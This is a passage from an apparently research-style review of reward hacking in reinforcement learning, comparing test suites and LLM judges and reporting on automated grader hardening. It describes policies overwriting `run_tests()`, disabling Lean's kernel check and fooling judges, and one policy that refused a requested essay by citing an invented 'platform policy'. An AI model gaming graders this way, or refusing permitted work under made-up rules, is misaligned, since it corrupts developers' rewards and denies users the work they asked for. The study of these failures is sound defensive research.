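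A grader that rejects everything would also score 0%, and at first this grader rejected nearly everything. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference solution, which didn't use the standard method for submitting such programs. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. Every honest attempt failed at three of the four checkpoints they report for the unadjusted graders. After they relaxed the two faulty defences, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed and the known exploits still failed.

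On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the loop did use a solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In training, those lost passes would be false negatives, so a repair can make the reward less accurate overall even if it blocks more attacks.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, mostly avoided this cost. They begin by moving the grader into a separate container and copying only the expected output files across. The hacker and fixer, both GPT-5.6 Luna on these tasks, then run for up to 15 rounds. Each repair must pass a review, accept a collection of earlier honest solutions and let a new solver pass. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, they tested the result with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5:

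| Stage | Attack success, grading code hidden | Attack success, grading code shown | Honest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grader in a separate container | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

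The first attack rate fell by 58 points, and moving the grader accounts for about 40 of them. The move made a whole class of exploits impossible, so it required no search for individual ones. Searching for individual exploits afterward cost an estimated $1.45 per task, cheap enough for a training set.

The repairs also narrowed the gap between attackers. With the grading code hidden, Opus 5 succeeded 47 points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro before hardening and 4 points more often afterward. If that pattern held in training, a stronger policy would have less to gain from exploiting a repaired grader. But both attackers predated the repairs, and neither had trained against the repaired grader. Zeng and colleagues leave the use of their method in reinforcement learning to future work.

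### Whether the holes run out

If a grader has a finite number of exploitable holes, each repair leaves fewer of them, and developers will eventually have a grader that is good enough to freeze. The Qwen team argues instead that a stronger policy will find holes that a weaker one couldn't, so the grader has to keep changing along with the policy, which the team calls *co-evolution*.

The strongest evidence for the first reading is that some repairs block many exploits at once. After Zeng and colleagues moved the KernelBench grader to a separate container and timed programs from outside, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate without the grading code fell from 85.5% to zero. Repairs can also catch more than the exploit that prompted them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes new tests for eight tasks, written to reject 12 wrong patches. The new tests rejected 31 of the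 437 leaderboard patches that had passed those tasks, including the original 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so some of them may be correct.

Other results favour the second reading. In the June experiment on KernelBench, the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, although the publicly known ones had stopped working by the eighth. One Terminal-Bench task from the later work shows how this can happen. The hacker replaced a function that the tests used to compare numbers, so the fixer wrote a new one. The hacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. The hacker then made up answers for the tested cases, skipped tests and ended the program early, and each trick needed another repair. But this sequence also ended, and Opus 5 failed to beat the final version in three attempts with the grading code in view.

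The table of 15 rounds is the closest thing to a direct test, but its results are ambiguous. With the code hidden, Opus 5's success fell by about 6 points per round in the first two rounds and about 0.1 in the last ten. A finite list of holes would produce this kind of leveling off, but success should then level off near zero, not at 12%. Perhaps Luna couldn't find the remaining holes, or couldn't repair them without blocking honest solutions. With the code shown, Opus 5's success was 63% at the end and still falling by almost a point per round.

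Holes in graders are hard to count. The June paper reports 323 hackable tasks in its audit of five benchmarks and the October paper reports 409, although both report 3,632 successful hacks. Different searches also find different holes. In the audit, altering correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks revealed five graders that accepted some of the resulting wrong outputs, but none of the one-shot attacks had hacked those five tasks.

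Training may not require closing every hole in a grader, only making the holes rare enough that the policy doesn't find them during a run. This seems hard under the idealised update from earlier, which assumes the policy samples every program in proportion to its probability. Suppose honest work passes half the time, a trick always passes and the step size *η* is 1. If the trick starts at 0.09% of attempts, as in the `run_tests()` experiment, it makes up half of them after about 14 steps. If a repair makes the trick 100 times rarer at the start, reaching half takes about 23 steps, a delay of only nine.

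A real policy makes a limited number of attempts, so it may never find a rare exploit. With 512 attempts per step, it would try the original trick about every other step and the rarer one about once in 217 steps. In a 300-step run, it would have a 25% chance of never trying the rarer trick, and so of never being rewarded for it. But a more capable policy may try it more often, and a longer run offers more chances. Whether a repaired grader lasts therefore depends on how rare the repairs make exploits, compared with how quickly greater capability and longer runs increase the chances of finding them.

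The Qwen team's claim that no fixed reward can last is stronger than its evidence. The team's unmonitored run shows one fixed reward failing for one model, but doesn't show that the final version of the monitor, frozen and combined with the tests, would fail for the next model. The automated repair results don't show that a frozen grader would last either, since attackers could still beat the best version on some tasks.

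To decide between the readings, researchers would have to count new exploits per unit of search, such as per 1,000 attempts, after each repair. They could start with the same attacker and then use a stronger one. If holes form a finite list, the rate should fall towards zero and stay low with the stronger attacker. If the Qwen team is right, the rate should jump with each stronger attacker, even after the previous one has stopped finding new exploits. Replacing Luna with a stronger model after round 15 would also show whether the 12% reflects Luna's limits or holes that are hard to repair.

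The same count would be even more informative in a training run. Developers could freeze a repaired grader, train several policies of increasing strength against it, and check the solutions that pass with tests and reviewers that never influence the reward. Qwen's reviewing agent already looks for new shortcuts after each interval, so developers could start with the number it finds per 1,000 attempts, as long as someone also checked what it missed.

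## What test-graded and judge-graded tasks share, and what separates them

Developers can freeze or repair a judge just as they can a test suite, so the two kinds of grader don't differ in whether they can change over time. The table compares them on this and five other features.

| Feature | Frozen human-written suite | Model-written tests | Tests mixed with a judge | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
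| Learned part | None | The choice of tests | Part of the reward | The whole verdict |
| Change over time | Only when developers repair it | None if frozen; otherwise with each attempt or round | When developers change the tests, the judge or the formula | None if developers freeze the model and its prompt |
| Dependence on the grader's skill | On the people who wrote the tests | On the model that wrote the tests | On the test writers and, for some attempts, the judge | On the judge, for every attempt |
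| Openness to persuasion | None | None, unless the writer reads the attempt | As much as the formula allows | On every attempt |
| Repeatable verdict | Yes, apart from unreliable tests | Yes, once the tests exist | Mostly | Mostly |
| Reference solution that can expose a false positive | Usually | Usually for existing projects, often not for new software | Usually, if the tests come from an existing project | Only for tasks with a known answer |

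The closest thing to a clean difference between test-graded and judge-graded tasks is whether the grader can be persuaded. An ordinary test suite gives two programs the same verdict if they behave the same way on the tested inputs, but a judge that reads the code may not. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines six kinds of edit that could bias a judge, including random variable names and comments that claim expert authorship, neither of which changes what a program does.

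*R2E-Gym* (2025) points out a corresponding weakness in tests, which can't distinguish between patches that pass the same number of them, even if one patch is plainly worse. It also found that, on a small subset of problems, up to 10% of model-written tests accepted wrong patches and rejected right ones.

The two differ much less in repeatability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges with the usual randomness in their output were 86% consistent with themselves, and different judges agreed 76% of the time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was more consistent on a different task. It judged how honestly agents had reported 774 incomplete reviews, with eight verdicts on each, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases.

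Repeatability also gives little protection. If a judge accepts a bad program 86% of the time, the policy still receives 86% of the reward for it on average. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, random errors did less damage than consistent ones.

### How policies win over judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when policies train against judges on general requests, such as writing an essay. They chose gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, had learned from the gold-standard judge to write out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies using each small judge's scores as the reward, and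 had the gold-standard judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose too, but the researchers read the responses and found that the higher scores were misleading.

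One Llama-3.1-8B policy had stopped doing what users asked. When a user requested a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a "platform policy". It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that forbade this kind of essay. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

They rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times to target the trick, but it still worked, and it also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. Policies that started from two other models scored lower, so the trick may depend on the policy.

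The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted any of this. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with written rubrics agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 versus 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies still hacked it in the same way they hacked the other non-reasoning judges.

The capability gap doesn't explain the result either, since a policy with 8 billion parameters fooled far stronger judges. With tests, Qwen3-4B similarly learned to overwrite `run_tests()`, which takes little programming skill. In both cases, one simple behaviour earned the reward on almost any task. Refusing wouldn't work on a test suite, because a policy that doesn't write a patch fails the tests however well it defends the refusal.

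### Wrong answers that look right

A judge can also accept wrong answers that contain no such trick. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths questions, judged its own answers without a reference, and was then trained to favour the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel of three judges accepted more than half of them, even though all three had to agree.

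Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without lengthy reasoning. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, the judge's pass rate exceeds *a* by

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × FNR

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can't be larger than 1 − *a*. When Zhou let the model reason normally and it answered about 84% of questions correctly, the gap after training was under 9 points.

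The same formula applies to a test suite. As a policy gets better at the task, it gives fewer wrong answers that either kind of grader could accept as correct. Training against a judge didn't always widen the gap. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, only three of five runs showed significant inflation.

Zhou tested selection on code without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems, and the same model picked the ones it judged best. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the hidden tests' pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so the small judge's preference barely helped find programs that worked. In competition maths, a different model's gap reached 35 points with 16 candidates. These results don't show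 what a policy would learn from such a judge.

### Errors that are harder to detect

A more capable policy makes fewer errors, but a judge may miss a larger share of those that remain. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions on maths, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

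*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern on difficult maths. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all detected errors more easily in the work of Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

A more skilled judge is only a partial solution. On the hard maths problems in *Variation in Verification*, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, as they became more capable. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 overlooked many kinds of error in proofs it hadn't written that it seldom made in its own.

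Even so, a stronger policy doesn't necessarily outpace the judge. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and rejects wrong ones at the rates in *Variation in Verification*:

| Invented policy | Right answers | Errors the judge rejects | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 68% | 43% |
| Strong, on easier tasks | 80% | 17% | 17% |
| Strong, on harder tasks | 50% | 17% | 45% |

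This resembles the earlier hypothesis about tests, that stronger policies look more trustworthy on easy tasks and less so on hard ones. But the causes differ, because a coherent explanation can make a judge more likely to accept an error, while a faulty program passes a test suite only if it behaves correctly on the tested inputs.

A judge would be most useful among programs that have already passed their tests. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang had judges read such programs from MBPP without running them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a random correct program above a random wrong one 89% of the time when a model with 1.5 billion parameters had written the wrong ones, but only 62% of the time when it judged its own programs. Guessing would give 50%. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 79% and 64%.

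When the two larger models judged each other's programs, all the results stayed between 59% and 64%. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from the programs, though Zhang couldn't rule out that models are also worse at judging their own work.

The experiment covers only two frontier models and one set of short problems. The weak and strong models' programs came from different collections, so the drop may not be due to skill alone. In most cases, the wrong programs a judge assessed came from problems where the same model had no correct program for comparison, so the judges may partly have been recognising problems with weak tests. But if the pattern holds more widely, a judge would add the least protection when the policy is strong, which is when developers would most want it.

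### What running the code adds

An LLM judge can be wrong about something that running the code would check. In the repair experiment in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a judge claimed 92 times that a new test blocked a particular wrong patch. Running the code settled 61 of those claims, 30 of which were false. Even after the audit discarded tests that failed on the reference solution, 16 of 42 such claims were false.

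Some graders that check results by running programs have been difficult to attack. The audit also covered Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that asks for scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an hour per task to work out how the grader probably scored answers, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It could not read the tests or tamper with the grading. It passed none of the 61 tasks that finished. On SWE-bench Verified, where it could see the fail-to-pass tests, the same model had gotten wrong patches accepted on 57.8% of tasks.

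None of the 61 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. A simpler attack with access to the tests succeeded on one of 67 science tasks by reconstructing the grader's supposedly hidden data from a fixed random seed.

These graders were also less accurate than the failed attacks suggest. When the audit ran a total of 780 altered outputs through them, five of 40 graders accepted wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations in the table were not numbers. Another accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and fixing that grader would require an expert to decide how much error is acceptable.

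The agent had attempted four of these five tasks and failed all four, so its failures don't show that the graders were accurate.

Even a formal proof checker's reliability depends on how the grader calls it. Lean is a programming language whose core, the *kernel*, mechanically checks mathematical proofs. On one task in Terminal-Bench 4.1, an attacker who had read the grading code submitted a proof with a custom tactic (a small program for building proofs) that turned off the kernel's usual check, and the grader accepted the proof.

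### What a reference is worth

A judge may also have a reference answer, but it has to compare the submitted answer with the reference correctly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that received the correct answer to each maths problem. One of them, R1-Distill-Verifier, still accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, whereas a program that compared the two answers would have rejected it every time. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each of the tested strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

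Lyu and colleagues then asked which loophole a policy would exploit first. For each loophole, they multiplied the policy's chance of producing it before reinforcement learning by the judge's chance of accepting it. With 256 attempts per step, a string that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited the judge, it started with the loophole that had the highest expected number of rewards. The loophole the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

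The same calculation should apply to tests, where the acceptance rate for a given wrong program is usually 0 or 100%. The `run_tests()` trick, for example, was rare at first, but the grader accepted it reliably. Exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs also occurred only on hard problems, where honest work seldom earned a reward, which fits the earlier account of how a trick spreads under a fixed test suite.

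The researchers had planted the strings in the policy's earlier training. Without this planting, a policy trained against the most vulnerable core judge did not exploit it within 300 steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which planted loophole spreads first than of how often policies find loopholes unaided.

Developers can check code by comparing how the reference and the submitted program behave, as the audit did, and that check doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Liu and colleagues had no comparable check for their essays. They measured success with a second judge, but the same trick fooled it, and they discovered the problem by reading the responses.

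### Whether a learned part makes tests like a judge

A learned part doesn't always make a code grader behave like a judge, and model-written tests often avoid the problems of an LLM judge. If developers check the tests against a reference solution and freeze them before training, the model that wrote them never receives an attempt as input, so the policy can't influence its output.

The inference also fails when a judge can only veto attempts that pass the tests, since a policy that fools the judge still earns no reward for code that fails them. With a reference solution, developers can also sample the passing attempts and estimate how many wrong ones the judge misses.

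Test-graded tasks become much more like judge-graded ones when a judge ranks the attempts that pass, and the ranking matters more as the policy improves and more attempts pass. The tests still rule out refusals and many broken programs. But some incorrect programs pass, and Zhang's results suggest that judges may have trouble recognising them when a strong model wrote the code.

The comparison is also stronger when no reference exists. Zhou tested one substitute for a reference by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On grade-school maths, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. The prompt that produced the 71.9% figure had already told the judge to recompute the answer, so that instruction wasn't enough by itself.

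The substitute worked less well on code. The judge's own solution in effect served as the reference, so the reference was only as good as the judge's programming ability. For a judge with 8 billion parameters choosing among 16 programs, the gap between its verdicts and the hidden tests fell from 38 points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion, the gap rose from 59 points to 64 because most of its own solutions were wrong.

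Model-written tests for new software have the same weakness. There is no accepted solution to check them against, so running them can't show that the test writer misunderstood the task. The policy still can't turn a failed test into a pass with a persuasive explanation. But as tasks get harder, the reward depends more on whether the test writer can solve them, so the capability gap matters even when tests decide every reward.
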